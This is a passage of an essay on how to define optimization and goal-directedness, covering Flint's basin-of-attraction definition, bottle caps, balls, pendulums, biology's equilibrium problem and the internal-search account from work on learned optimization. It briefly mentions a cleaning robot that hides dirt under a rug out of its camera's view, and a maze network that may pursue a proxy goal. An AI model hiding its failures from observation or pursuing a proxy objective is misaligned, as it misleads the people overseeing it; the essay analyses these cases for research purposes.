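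The other case is a satellite in orbit. A small push puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back. Flint later gives an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into. But in the strict sense, a stable limit cycle attracts the paths near it, and an ideal orbit does not attract the orbits beside it. His original verdict is therefore correct for an ideal satellite and a particular orbit. Thin air gradually slows a real satellite in a low orbit, and the Johns Hopkins colleague observes that it tends to end up as burnt debris on the ground. If that is the target, the satellite behaves much like the ball in the valley.

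Whether something is an optimizing system depends on which target is meant. The billiard table is an optimizing system for the balls being still, but not for the balls being in any particular place. The question about the bottle cap is whether it optimizes for keeping water in the bottle, and Flint says it does not.

A definition by convergence to a target leaves open which targets should count. One commenter thinks that in practice people's judgments depend mostly on this choice, because they suspect optimization when the end states seem to them to form a natural class. What seems natural depends on what they have seen before. Hardly anyone would call "all the balls are still" a goal, even though it seems like a natural class to almost everyone.

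### From a ball to a ball with a robot

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. He shows how it can become stronger by adding an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The target and the ball's possible starting places stay the same, but the system can now deal with obstacles that would have stopped the ball on its own.

| Disturbance | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
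|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the ball up the slope | It rolls back | It rolls back |
| Someone lays a plank across the slope | It stops at the plank | The robot lifts it over |
| The ball turns into a cube | It stays where it is | The robot can carry it down |
| A fault shuts down the robot | Does not apply | The ball rolls down unaided |
| A fault reverses the robot's goal | Does not apply | The robot takes the ball to the top |

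The plank, the cube and the reversed goal come from Flint, who does not say what the robot would do with a cube. He measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions someone can disturb it along, and by how much, without changing where it ends up. He says the ball with the robot is more robust by this measure than the ball alone.

He also notes that the robot introduces new weaknesses. Changing one bit of its memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling downhill. In this example, though, a disabled robot does little harm, because gravity still takes the ball to the bottom unless the robot has fallen in the way. The more serious fault is one that leaves the robot working but changes what it works towards. (Flint calls the ease of making such a change "retargetability".)

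The ball with a robot can overcome planks, but one wrong sign in the code can reverse the robot's goal and send the ball to the top. This makes it difficult to put the two systems on a single scale, because someone has to decide how many planks count as much as one wrong sign. Flint's ranking is reasonable because planks are far more common than that fault in most valleys, but it depends on which disturbances are likely, not just on how many dimensions there are.

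Stuart Armstrong proposes a similar scale for bottle caps. He imagines a superintelligent cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and has manufacturing arms to help. No human could expect to get it off. An ordinary cap also stays on, but in a much narrower set of circumstances, and Armstrong suggests that this difference distinguishes it from a genuine optimizer.

Someone replied by asking how to count or weight the circumstances. They argued that in likely conditions, boulders outperform individual people at some tasks, such as blocking a mountain path for a century, since a person would have to eat and sleep. The boulder is the better optimizer if we weight circumstances by how often they occur, but the person is better if we give more weight to clever opponents, because someone with a crowbar could move the boulder in an afternoon.

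Flint's definition can separate the two caps without counting circumstances. If someone managed to pull off the superintelligent cap, it could use its arms to climb back on, so its basin includes states in which it is lying on the floor. An ordinary cap would stay on the floor. This ability to return distinguishes the caps more clearly than the number of removal attempts each can resist, but an object doesn't need intelligence to return.

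### Two bottles that do converge

The Johns Hopkins colleague tests the exclusion of the bottle cap by imagining one made of a material that lets water molecules in but not out. If the bottle is in a sealed room, every water molecule eventually hits the cap and passes through, so the water ends up in the bottle wherever it started. This would count as an optimizing system, but no passive material could do it in a room at a uniform temperature, because it would concentrate the vapour without using energy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

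The following two bottles are inventions that make the same point without breaking any physical laws.

The first is a bottle with a hinged lid and a spring. The spring closes the lid from any angle up to 90 degrees to within 1 degree of shut, which narrows the range of angles by a factor of 90, or about 6.5 bits. If someone opens the lid, it closes again, whereas an ordinary cap left beside the bottle stays there. If the target is to have the water inside and the lid shut, the basin contains every state with the water inside, whatever the lid's angle. The basin is therefore larger than the target set, and the bottle is an optimizing system for that target.

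Like an ordinary cap, the lid will not bring back spilled water. But in an office where people forget to close their bottles, it will keep more water in than the cap by returning to a target. It differs from the cap only in having a cheap spring, which plays the same part as gravity does for the ball. Few people who refuse to call a cap an optimizer would call the lid one because of the spring.

The second bottle has no cap and stands in a sealed 100-litre box at 20 °C. A cooling system outside the box keeps the bottle's inner surface at 2 °C, colder than anything else in the box. Half a litre of water starts out anywhere in the box, as puddles, drops or vapour. Water on the warmer surfaces evaporates, and the vapour condenses in the cold bottle. Eventually only about half a gram remains in the air, and almost all the rest is in the bottle. If someone takes out a spoonful and pours it on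 the floor of the box, it evaporates and condenses in the bottle again.

This open bottle meets every clause of the definition, with "nearly all the water is in the bottle" as the target. Removing the cap creates the optimizing system, because with the cap on, any water outside would have to stay outside. By the comparison test, the cap helped in the office by keeping water in, but in the box it would be an obstacle whenever some of the water started outside.

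Flint has in effect accepted a case like the open bottle. In reply to a comment about evaporation, he said that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in one central place would be an optimizing system by his definition. He compared it to a ball rolling downhill and said that it has nothing resembling agency. So these bottles do not refute his definition as he understands it. They do show that the definition can exclude the bottle cap and still include other passive objects, because it separates things that return to a target from things that merely stay put.

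Anyone who agrees with Flint about the ball can accept this. It is more of a problem for someone inspecting a trained controller, because many of the controller's parts settle to a fixed value.

### What else gets in

The commenter vivek 1 makes a similar complaint using the example of a metal bar. If one end is hot and the other cold, heat flows along the bar until the temperature is the same throughout. The bar easily meets the definition because it can start with any of a huge number of uneven temperature distributions and end in a much smaller set of even ones.

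An insulated bar scores much higher than the ball. If the bar has ten segments, each at one of 100 possible temperatures, there are $100^{10}$ possible distributions, but all the segments match in only 100 of them. Going from any distribution to a matching one is a contraction by a factor of $100^9$, or about 60 bits, compared with 10 bits for the ball. Dividing the bar into finer segments would make the number even larger. The number clearly does not measure how much the bar resembles an optimizer.

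The same commenter points out that even a bottle cap springs back into shape when squeezed slightly. A program might similarly push the average size of a neural network's weights towards some value without anyone intending it to. The definition counts all of these as optimization, and vivek 1 suggests adding some account of which cases are interesting. Robustness will not identify them. As the commenter observes, a metal bar still conducts heat after a small piece is cut from it, whereas removing a small piece of an AI's computer might disable it completely.

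Another commenter, crediting the example to Ramana Kumar, asks whether putting a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there. Matter that falls in does not come out, so the black hole grows and does not shrink on any relevant timescale. But a star on a stable orbit far from the centre does not tend to fall in, just as Flint's ideal satellite does not tend to fall to Earth. Only matter that comes close enough or loses enough speed converges on the black hole. This makes the galaxy a weaker counterexample than the metal bar, which evens out from almost any starting point.

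The black hole is more of a problem for a proposal in the comments on Flint's essay. The proposal returns to individual objects, and counts an object as "solving" a task if adding it to an environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the task's target. A robot builder solves the task of making a chair if adding it to a room full of wood reliably produces a chair. By the same rule, a black hole could solve the task of swallowing nearby gas, and the cooling system solves the task of filling the open bottle. The commenter limits the proposal to "interesting" tasks, and admits that it would also include an accounting program, which helps a person converge on correct accounts. As with the metal bar, excluding the unwanted cases depends on the word "interesting", which nobody has defined.

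A more mathematical objection is that the score depends on the choice of configuration space. Someone can add dummy variables to the description of any system, along with a rule that resets them to zero at every step. Each dummy variable with two possible values doubles the number of starting states but not the number of end states, so it adds one bit to the score. Ten of them would raise the ball's score from 10 bits to 20, and a thousand would make it look like a very powerful optimizer, although the ball rolls exactly as before.

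The commenter who raised this suggests using the simplest adequate description of the system, but notes that different observers may disagree about which is simplest. A theorem limits this kind of disagreement for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Switching to another programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the output. The commenter would like a similar guarantee for optimization but thinks it may be impossible.

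Flint requires states to be physical, which blocks part of this objection, because a dummy variable that exists only on paper is not part of any physical system. But physical dummy variables are easy to build. The commenter's less extreme example is a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero, so that if someone overwrites the zero, the program restores it. If the variable takes up 64 bits of memory, the program contracts $2^{64}$ possible values to one, which is 64 bits of contraction. The square-root program cannot score higher on a variable of the same size. Counting bits therefore fails to distinguish Flint's central example from a program that only writes zeros. Even if both programs meet the definition, this is a reason not to use the amount of contraction to compare different systems.

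### What gets left out

The definition also seems to leave out some clear cases of optimization. One commenter describes a program that finds the lowest point of a convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, by working out a formula for the slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For $f(x) = x^2 - 6x$, the slope is $2x - 6$, so the program solves $2x - 6 = 0$ and answers 3. It doesn't make a series of improving guesses, and nothing visibly moves from a basin into a target set.

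Flint called this a fascinating case and asked why the need for time was an objection, and whether it was just inelegant that nobody could tell from a single moment if optimization was happening. The commenter said it was more than that, because mathematicians usually write optimization problems without mentioning time, as in "find the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ smallest". The commenter would therefore find it surprising if a definition of optimization had to mention time.

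Someone else tried to fit the one-step solver into Flint's definition by looking at the memory location where it writes its answer. That location could contain anything at first and contains 3 at the end, so it goes from a large set of states to a small one. The objector replied that the same is true of every deterministic program that outputs anything. The defender more or less agreed, and accepted that they would all count as optimizers, though not very interesting ones. On this reading the solver counts as an optimizer, but so does the program that writes zeros, and nothing makes the solver more of an optimizer than a program that prints a random number someone typed into its code.

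Perturbations do not clearly separate the two kinds of solver. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 before the one-step solver uses it, the program answers 4 and never corrects itself. But a program that repeatedly steps downhill would also go to 4 if someone changed the 6 in its stored copy of the function. Its only advantage is that people can overwrite one memory location, the current guess, and it will still reach the right answer. That is a weak reason to call only one of them an optimizer when both were written to solve the same problem.

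The two kinds of computation can also occur in the same program. Suppose a solver derives the equation $x^2 - 2 = 0$ for the point it needs and calls Flint's program to find the square root. Under the definition, that step counts as optimization because it converges on $\sqrt2$, but the rest of the solver, which turned the original problem into an equation, does not count. The commenter sees a possible difficulty here for AI, since a system might use repeated improvement on small subproblems and combine the results in some other way. Knowing the target of each subproblem would not necessarily reveal the target of the whole system.

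Flint has a partial defence, because a solver usually works inside some larger system. If a delivery company computes the best route in one step but does so again whenever a road closes, then the company, its vans and its computer together tend towards short routes despite disturbances. Flint's definition covers that larger system but not the solver in isolation, which is the case Filan cares about, since he wanted to examine a program before letting it act on anything.

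Goals without an end point cause a smaller problem. The commenter who mentioned the black hole also imagines somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible. Whatever speed this person reaches, they will try to go faster, so no set of states is the target. Flint notes the same problem with a person trying to make money, where there is a continuous gradient instead of a fixed point. One could pick a threshold, such as 200 kilometres an hour, but then the definition would treat 201 and 2,000 as equally good. Ranking the states, as several commenters suggest, is a better fix and would leave most of Flint's approach unchanged.

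The most awkward case that Flint's definition leaves out is a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible. If someone disturbs the pieces, the AI stops pursuing the goal and does not put them back. Until then, it might lock the door, watch for visitors and prepare for earthquakes. But it keeps the pieces in position only if they start there, so the basin is the same as the target set and the AI scores 0 bits. The pieces also do not return to the target set after a perturbation.

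Flint excludes the capped bottle for those two reasons. If they are good reasons, they also exclude the AI, although it plans, watches and acts, and almost everyone would readily call it an optimizer. The commenter who invented the case concludes that the definition should not require the basin to be larger than the target set. But without that requirement, the definition would include the cap again unless something else excluded it.

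Flint's best answer is probably to expand the configuration space beyond the chess pieces to include the room and everyone in it. Suppose a visitor's hand is moving towards the white king, and the AI steers the visitor away. States with a hand near the board now lead to states with the board undisturbed and nobody near it, so the basin is larger than the target set. Enlarging the description of the bottle does much less to make the cap count as an optimizer. A molecule that hits the cap bounces back, but others are always heading for it, so the water as a whole is no further from escaping than before, and the cap does nothing to stop someone who is about to unscrew it.

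## Extra conditions meant to exclude marbles and pendulums

Philosophers of biology encountered the same problem with the ball decades before Flint published his definition in 2020. They wanted to know in what sense a woodpecker hunting for grubs aims at something, given that ordinary physical causes produce every peck. An answer based purely on a system's behavior was attractive because it didn't require minds or future events that cause earlier ones.

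Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book, and later Ernest Nagel identified two signs of goal-directed behaviour. The first is *plasticity*, which means that the system can reach the goal from different starting points or along different routes. The second is *persistence*, which means that the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal. Nagel's example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles release less. When it sweats, its kidneys remove water more slowly and its muscles release more.

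Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), describes the same two signs in terms of forces. Deflecting forces push a system away from its goal state, and restoring forces push it back. Behaviour is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction, and persistent if these forces eventually cancel the deflecting ones, within limits.

A marble in a bowl has both plasticity and persistence. In a spherical bowl with a 10-centimetre radius, gravity pushes a 5-gram marble that is 1 centimetre off centre back towards the centre with a force of about 0.005 newtons, whichever side it is on. At 2 centimetres the force is twice as strong. Plasticity corresponds to a basin of attraction larger than the target set, and persistence to a return after a perturbation. So Sommerhoff and Nagel already had something close to a convergence definition, with the same false positives.

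Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state an equilibrium system. A marble, a damped pendulum and a mammal's blood all fit this definition, so a useful extra condition has to include the blood while excluding the marble and the pendulum. He calls the search for such a condition the equilibrium problem.

### Six conditions and the pendulums that defeat them

Marbles and pendulums seem too simple to have goals. Following Sommerhoff, Nagel therefore required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure". One difficulty is that Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau works through the possible readings and some later proposals, which he numbers S1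 to S6.

S1 requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. An ideal pendulum fails. Its equation of motion is

$$\theta'' = -\frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta - b\,\theta',$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical, $g$ the strength of gravity, $\ell$ the length of the string and $b$ the friction, and everything except the angle is constant. But suppose the bob hangs from a rubber band. Then $\ell$ changes with the local temperature, which nobody could work out from gravity. Or suppose the pendulum hangs beneath a drifting balloon, so that $g$ changes with altitude (it is about 0.3% weaker at 10 kilometres). Both pendulums now meet S1, and nobody would say that a change in the weather had given them a goal. Most real pendulums meet S1 anyway, since their length and the air resistance vary slightly, so the condition excludes little besides textbook examples.

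Temperature and altitude affect how the bob swings, but gravity alone brings it back. S2 therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. The blood system meets this condition, with its kidneys and muscles, but the rubber and balloon pendulums do not. Bedau responds with a steel bob that both gravity and a magnet underneath pull towards its lowest point. Adding a magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal, any more than sensitivity to temperature or altitude does. S2 also looks too strict, although Bedau doesn't press the point. A homing torpedo with a single rudder still homes in on the ship, even though it has only one way to correct its course.

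S3 also requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism act separately, but it also excludes the blood system. The kidneys and muscles each respond directly only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to each other. Counting responses to the same quantity as coordination would readmit the blood system, but it would also readmit the magnetic pendulum, because the forces from gravity and the magnet both depend on the position of the bob.

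S4 requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring ones. All the pendulums fail this condition, because the forces that pull the bob back match the forces that moved it. Unfortunately, almost everything with a goal fails too, since persistence consists of this kind of matching. For example, if an animal's kidneys worked at a rate unrelated to how much the animal drank, the water in its blood would not stay at 90%.

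Nagel amended the condition after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized it. The amended version, S5, allows the two kinds of force to match as long as the match results from how the system's parts fit together, and not just from the laws of nature. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine's shaft and swing outwards as it speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. Bedau replies that if someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer comes back, because gravity alone doesn't return a marble to any particular spot. The match between the forces therefore depended on the shape of the bowl, just as it depended on the governor's linkage in the engine.

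S6, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces not be simple and direct. The marble seems to fail this condition, while the woodpecker and a guided missile pass. As a counterexample, Bedau describes an elaborate pendulum. A steel bob hangs from a rubber band beneath a balloon and swings over an electromagnet, and this pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one. Everything is in a chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. He thinks this device is no more goal-directed than a bob on a string.

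He is surely right about that, but the contraption is weaker evidence against S6 than it looks. If someone pushes the bob aside, the magnet pulls it back at once, however many cars are on the bridge. Most of the complications affect the strength of the pull, while few steps connect the push to the pull. A fairer test would add steps between the two. For example, the displaced bob might open a tap that fills a bucket, whose weight then drags the bob back. A toilet cistern works on much the same principle, and people may be less sure that a cistern regulates nothing. S6 might also wrongly exclude Nagel's own example, the Watt governor, because only a few pieces of metal connect its shaft to its valve, and that connection may count as simple and direct.

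Cases like the cistern matter because Bedau's procedure relies on confident judgements about what has a goal. Okasha points out that Nagel and his opponent, the biologist Ernst Mayr, both took such judgements for granted and used them as data for testing their theories. Okasha questions whether the judgements reflect an objective property, partly because biologists do not use "goal-directed" as a technical term and rarely use it at all.

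Other conditions concern what is inside the system. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, read Nagel as requiring several parts that respond to one another, which a solid marble doesn't have. Mayr required an internal program, and called things like the marble, which natural laws alone govern, "teleomatic". These conditions exclude the marble more easily but give wrong answers in other cases. Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program without aiming at anything. An early cybernetic account required the mechanism to run on feedback from the goal, but the Holy Grail doesn't exist and so can't send signals, which would mean that nobody has ever searched for it.

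### Doing somebody some good

Bedau thinks that adding complications will never solve the problem. In his view, the marble lacks anyone or anything that benefits from its behaviour.

He distinguishes this from the idea that a system has a goal whenever people care where it ends up. That idea implies that there were no goals before there were people, and that undiscovered organisms have none now. It also implies that someone could give a marble a goal just by caring whether it returned to the bottom of the bowl.

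For Bedau, something is good for a plant or an animal if it promotes interests that the plant or animal has regardless of what anyone else thinks. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests.

Bedau tests his diagnosis by keeping the marble and bowl the same and adding a beneficiary. He imagines a creature that senses balance with an organ in which a marble-like object rests in a bowl-like one. He also imagines people who test how stable a surface is by setting a bowl with a marble in it on top. In both cases the marble rolls as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a larger system with a goal, such as keeping the creature upright. Bedau argues that the larger system's complexity does not make the difference, because a marble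 and bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system, and this would not give them a goal.

In a note, he adds that value is necessary but not sufficient, and that the value condition may be met if somebody only believed or intended the behaviour to be valuable. The bottle cap shows why value is not sufficient. Keeping the water in is good for the bottle's owner, but the cap has neither plasticity nor persistence. Okasha, following Mayr, makes a similar point about a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is.

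Requiring both convergence and value excludes the bottle cap and any marble that nobody benefits from. It does not exclude a bottle with a lid that springs shut, because the lid returns to its target and the bottle's owner benefits. Bedau could say that the lid is only part of a goal-directed system that includes its user, as he says of a marble used as an instrument.

The difference between benefiting from something and taking an interest in it can also be very small. If somebody bets £10 that a marble will come to rest in the middle of its bowl, the marble's behaviour benefits them when it does. It would be strange if placing the bet had met one of the conditions for the marble to have a goal.

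The value condition excludes too much, which is the more dangerous error for Filan's purpose. The cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under a rug, where its camera can't see it, may be very competent at hiding dirt, in many rooms and despite many obstacles. But nobody intended this and it does nobody any good, so Bedau's condition implies that hiding dirt is not the robot's goal, unless the robot has interests of its own. Someone who relied on that conclusion when deciding whether to switch the robot on would be badly misled.

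### A goal that a small change can redirect

A more recent candidate for the missing condition is what Flint calls "retargetability", which doesn't mention value. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target and leave it just as good at reaching the new one. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, since giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems and doesn't require them to have it, but it is a promising extra condition because it separates the robot from the ball without relying on vague ideas about complexity.

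A passive object can meet this condition, though. A ball might roll down a channel that forks, where the position of a light flap determines whether it ends up in a bowl on the left or one on the right. A 200-gram ball that descends 2 metres releases about 4 joules, while moving the flap might take a ten-thousandth of a joule. If every route had ten forks in a row, a few light levers could send the ball to any of 1,024 bowls, even though nothing in the apparatus senses or chooses anything.

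A defender of the condition could reply that the flap doesn't change the target. A ball will stay in either bowl once it is there, and the flap only affects which bowl it reaches from the top. If someone switches the flap to the right when the ball is already in the left bowl, the ball stays where it is, whereas a redirected robot would fetch it.

That is a good reply to the flap example, but it doesn't work for a long, smooth tray with a screw under its left end. If the screw holds that end 5 millimetres higher than the right, a marble placed anywhere in the tray rolls to the right. Lowering the left end by a centimetre moves the target to the left, and the marble reaches it just as reliably, even if it had already settled on the right.

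Turning a screw is not a microscopic change. But if the size of the change determines what counts as an optimizer, a robot with its goal stored in a memory chip would stop counting if its owner set the same goal with a large brass dial instead, even though it would pursue the goal just as well.

Requiring retargetability also excludes some systems that ought to count. Suppose engineers protect a robot from tampering by storing its goal in thousands of places and programming it to repair any copy that disagrees with the majority. No small change can redirect this robot, so it would not count as an optimizer under this condition, even though it pursues its goal more reliably than an ordinary robot does. Whether a system is retargetable still matters, because its owners may want to correct its goal and a thief may want to replace it, but this is a separate question from whether the system has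 a goal.

### Accepting the ball

Some researchers no longer try to exclude the ball. The Dovetail group counts such systems as optimizers. According to *Defining optimization*, others resist this because most people care about optimization for being unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is none of these. On this view, a marble in a bowl is an optimizer, and the definition shouldn't be changed just because the example is boring.

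Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock accept the ball because of a theory about how goal-directed systems work. In *Teleology*, McShea proposes that all such systems consist of something that moves within a larger field, which directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from the target ship. Because the sound covers a wide area, the torpedo can start from many places (plasticity) and recover when it strays (persistence). On this account, both abilities come from the field, and no goal has to act from the future.

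A bowl fits this description, with gravity as the field. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call a ball in a bowl "only minimally goal directed" because it is so simple. They also say that a lake's sloping bank directs rain persistently and plastically into the water. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, add the example of hurricanes, which form over warm oceans and restore themselves after disturbances.

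McShea's theory excludes an old mechanical watch that runs slow, because it stays slow until somebody resets it. It also excludes a helium atom in a balloon, because goal-directed things need a balance between direction from the field and freedom to wander. The water molecules in a capped bottle are in a similar situation to the helium, so the theory probably excludes the cap.

McShea and Babcock also exclude a thrown ball, because it doesn't return to its original path after a gust of wind. This is harder to justify. A ball knocked sideways in a bowl doesn't return to its original path either, but takes a new path to the same place. Similarly, if a falling rock's target is simply the ground, it gets there from any height, even if the wind blows it sideways. The rock would then be as plastic and persistent as the rain on the bank, and gravity directs both. It fails to be plastic and persistent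 only if someone picks a narrower target, such as one patch of sand. So a theory that accepts the rain seems to extend to falling rocks.

That need not be a problem for anyone who thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees. McShea and Babcock base the degree on how many nested levels of structure a system has and how many kinds of parts. A dung beetle that steers by the Milky Way has many levels and many systems running in parallel, whereas the ball has one level and no working parts. They think a continuous scale is useful because it encourages people to study what lies between the non-living and the living.

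Bedau's absurd pendulum is a problem for this scale. It has many parts and several layers, so it could rank well above the marble, even though Bedau designed it to show that such additions contribute nothing. To avoid this, the scale would have to count only the parts that help bring the bob back, and it would need a rule for identifying them.

### Measuring a bacterium, a finger and a ball

Lee and McShea suggest measuring plasticity and persistence directly and leaving the definition for later. For persistence, they count how many of a system's moves take it closer to the goal and correct for chance:

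$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of moves, $G$ is the number that go towards the goal, and $R$ is the probability that a random move would do so. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that never moves away from the goal scores 1.

To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line with slope $S$. Plasticity is $Q = 1/S$. A system that always heads straight for the goal has a slope and a plasticity of 1. Wandering makes the slope steeper and lowers the plasticity.

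The formulas were applied to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. Each bacterium's position along the channel was noted every half second. In one stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went towards the higher concentration. Chance would give 50%, so persistence was about 0.045.

The other subject was a person trying to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by touch, moving one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. Over 40 runs, the person began to sense the heat at an average distance of about 10 centimetres. Of the 120 moves that began between three and four grid units from the source, 85 went towards it. On that part of the grid, 44% of moves would have gone towards the source by chance, so persistence was 0.48.

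Lee and McShea did not measure a ball, but the formulas are easy to apply to the one in the valley full of thick oil. Every move takes the ball closer to the bottom, compared with half of random moves along a line, so its persistence is $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$. Its path is exactly as long as its starting distance from the bottom, so its plasticity is also 1.

| System | Persistence | Plasticity |
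|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | About 0.04 along most of the channel | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finish line |
| Person | 0.09 to 0.48 at distances up to 12 grid units | 0.18 |
| Ball in oil (calculated) | 1 | 1 |

The ball gets the maximum score for both, well above the bacteria and the person. If the valley contains air instead of oil, the ball's plasticity depends on when we stop measuring the distance it travels. Suppose the ball starts at rest and each swing carries it 80% as far from the bottom as the one before. By the time it comes to rest, it has travelled nine times its starting distance from the bottom, which gives a plasticity of 0.11. But Lee and McShea stop measuring when the system reaches the goal, and the ball first passes the bottom after travelling exactly its starting distance, so its plasticity is again 1 by their rule.

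They would object to this ranking of the three systems. They put little weight even on the difference between the bacteria and the person, because the two set-ups have so little in common. They could measure plasticity only for the bacteria that reached the finish line while the camera was running. They also say that a score on either measure can't establish whether a system is goal-directed, and they designed the measures for systems that people already agree about. Their main conclusions are that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that a system can score high on one of its two components and low on the other. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse.

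These conclusions are reasonable, but they don't solve field theory's problem with the ball. If the ball is only minimally goal-directed, the reason cannot be that it lacks persistence or plasticity.

### A word that covers nearly everything

Nagel considered counting every equilibrium system as goal-directed but decided against it. In a passage Bedau quotes, he wrote that almost all processes would then be goal-directed, so the concept "would not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous."

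This objection is strong against a yes-or-no concept of an optimizer but weaker against one that comes in degrees. Everything has a temperature, but the concept still helps people tell soup from ice because thermometers read higher in soup. Similarly, anyone who counts the ball as an optimizer needs a scale that ranks it well below the woodpecker. But the ball can rank highest on persistence and plasticity, and a measure of complexity may give a pendulum a higher score because its magnet runs on power from a distant waterfall.

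A related complaint is that almost anything can be a field. Babcock and McShea reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad and scientists still find it useful. This is a fair defence of using fields to explain things. A biologist who sees an animal navigating can usefully ask what large structure is guiding it, as researchers did when they put shields on dung beetles' heads and found that the beetles lost their way without a view of the sky. But the biologist already knows that the beetle is going somewhere. The theory is more help in explaining how it does so than in deciding which things have goals.

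Bedau also objects that if settling into a state is enough to make that state the goal, a broken system merely has a different goal. A refrigerator with a faulty thermostat might settle at −15 °C instead of 4 °C, and return to −15 °C after someone opened the door. On this account, it would be successfully pursuing −15 °C, although its owner would call it broken. This is a serious defect for a biologist trying to understand what kidneys are for. Someone inspecting a trained controller might still prefer to say that the refrigerator pursues −15 °C, because the temperature it actually maintains is the one that affects the food.

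## Definitions by internal search

A woodpecker and a marble can both recover from a push, but very different things happen inside them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities for ones that score high on an objective function, which the system itself explicitly represents.

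A program that plans delivery routes illustrates each part of the definition. The search space is the set of possible routes, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten stops. The search is whatever the program does to examine some of these routes and move towards better ones. The objective is the rule that scores each route, for example by its total length. The program must contain this rule and use it to choose between routes.

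The bottle cap fails these definitions because it sits on the neck without trying or rating other positions. A rock fails because nothing in it compares staying whole with falling apart. The ball in the valley seems to fail too, since it contains no list of places to go and nothing that works out their heights.

Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to argue that producing a good result is not enough to make something an optimizer. The cap keeps the water in, but its designer did the searching. They apply the same reasoning to most neural networks that label images, since training reduces the network's errors but the finished network does not, in general, optimize anything when it labels a photograph. A definition based on behaviour would have trouble excluding these cases because, as they point out, even a brick or a cap arguably behaves as if it had an objective, if only that of behaving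 exactly like a brick or a cap.

On AXRP, Hubinger gave another reason for looking inside. Two networks can behave identically in training even though one searches and the other follows rules of thumb. Even two networks that both search can have different objectives. Suppose a network learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it might go to the exit or to the arrow, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour in training. Hubinger thinks the outcome depends on which internal arrangements the training process favours. Asking whether training favours optimizers therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

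He expects training to favour search because it is fairly simple and works in new situations. For example, if each square of a 10-by-10 maze can be open or blocked, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible mazes. A short search program can handle them all, but no network could store a separate answer for each one.

But other short programs can also handle many mazes. Someone who keeps their left hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one, without comparing any routes. A network that followed this rule until it saw a green arrow would do well in training. In a larger maze it might make the mistake Hubinger is worried about, stopping at the arrow, even though it does no searching.

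### Sensing and acting

A commenter on Filan's bottle cap post proposed a condition that is easier to meet. An optimizer must have some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible actions that affect the system, and a connection from awareness to action that tends to increase some objective. The cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing.

The liver senses what is in the blood and can respond in different ways, so it can count as an optimizer of the blood's composition. It does not sense its owner's bank balance, and the commenter considers the state of the blood a very poor proxy for that. Filan would probably welcome this result. In a discussion of Flint's essay, he wrote that a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it performs its tasks fairly reliably and keeps the body stable, and he denied only that it optimizes income. Under the internal-search definition,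 the liver is not an optimizer of anything unless some part of it examines and scores options.

The bubbles in a pan of boiling water are a harder case. Another commenter on the same post used them to argue that optimizers exist only in the mind of the observer. A bubble moves towards lower pressure, grows and sometimes splits, much as a bacterium moves towards sugar, grows and divides. The commenter argued that people see agency in the bacterium only because they understand it less well. Filan replied that he could understand the UCB algorithm, a method of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs, down to the physical level, and it would still seem to him an optimization algorithm.

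The commenter who proposed the sensing test answered differently, saying that bubbles optimize for low pressure if and only if we say they have the "option" of moving another way. The commenter didn't mind leaving this fuzzy. But the same question arises for the ball, which can roll east or west depending on the slope beneath it.

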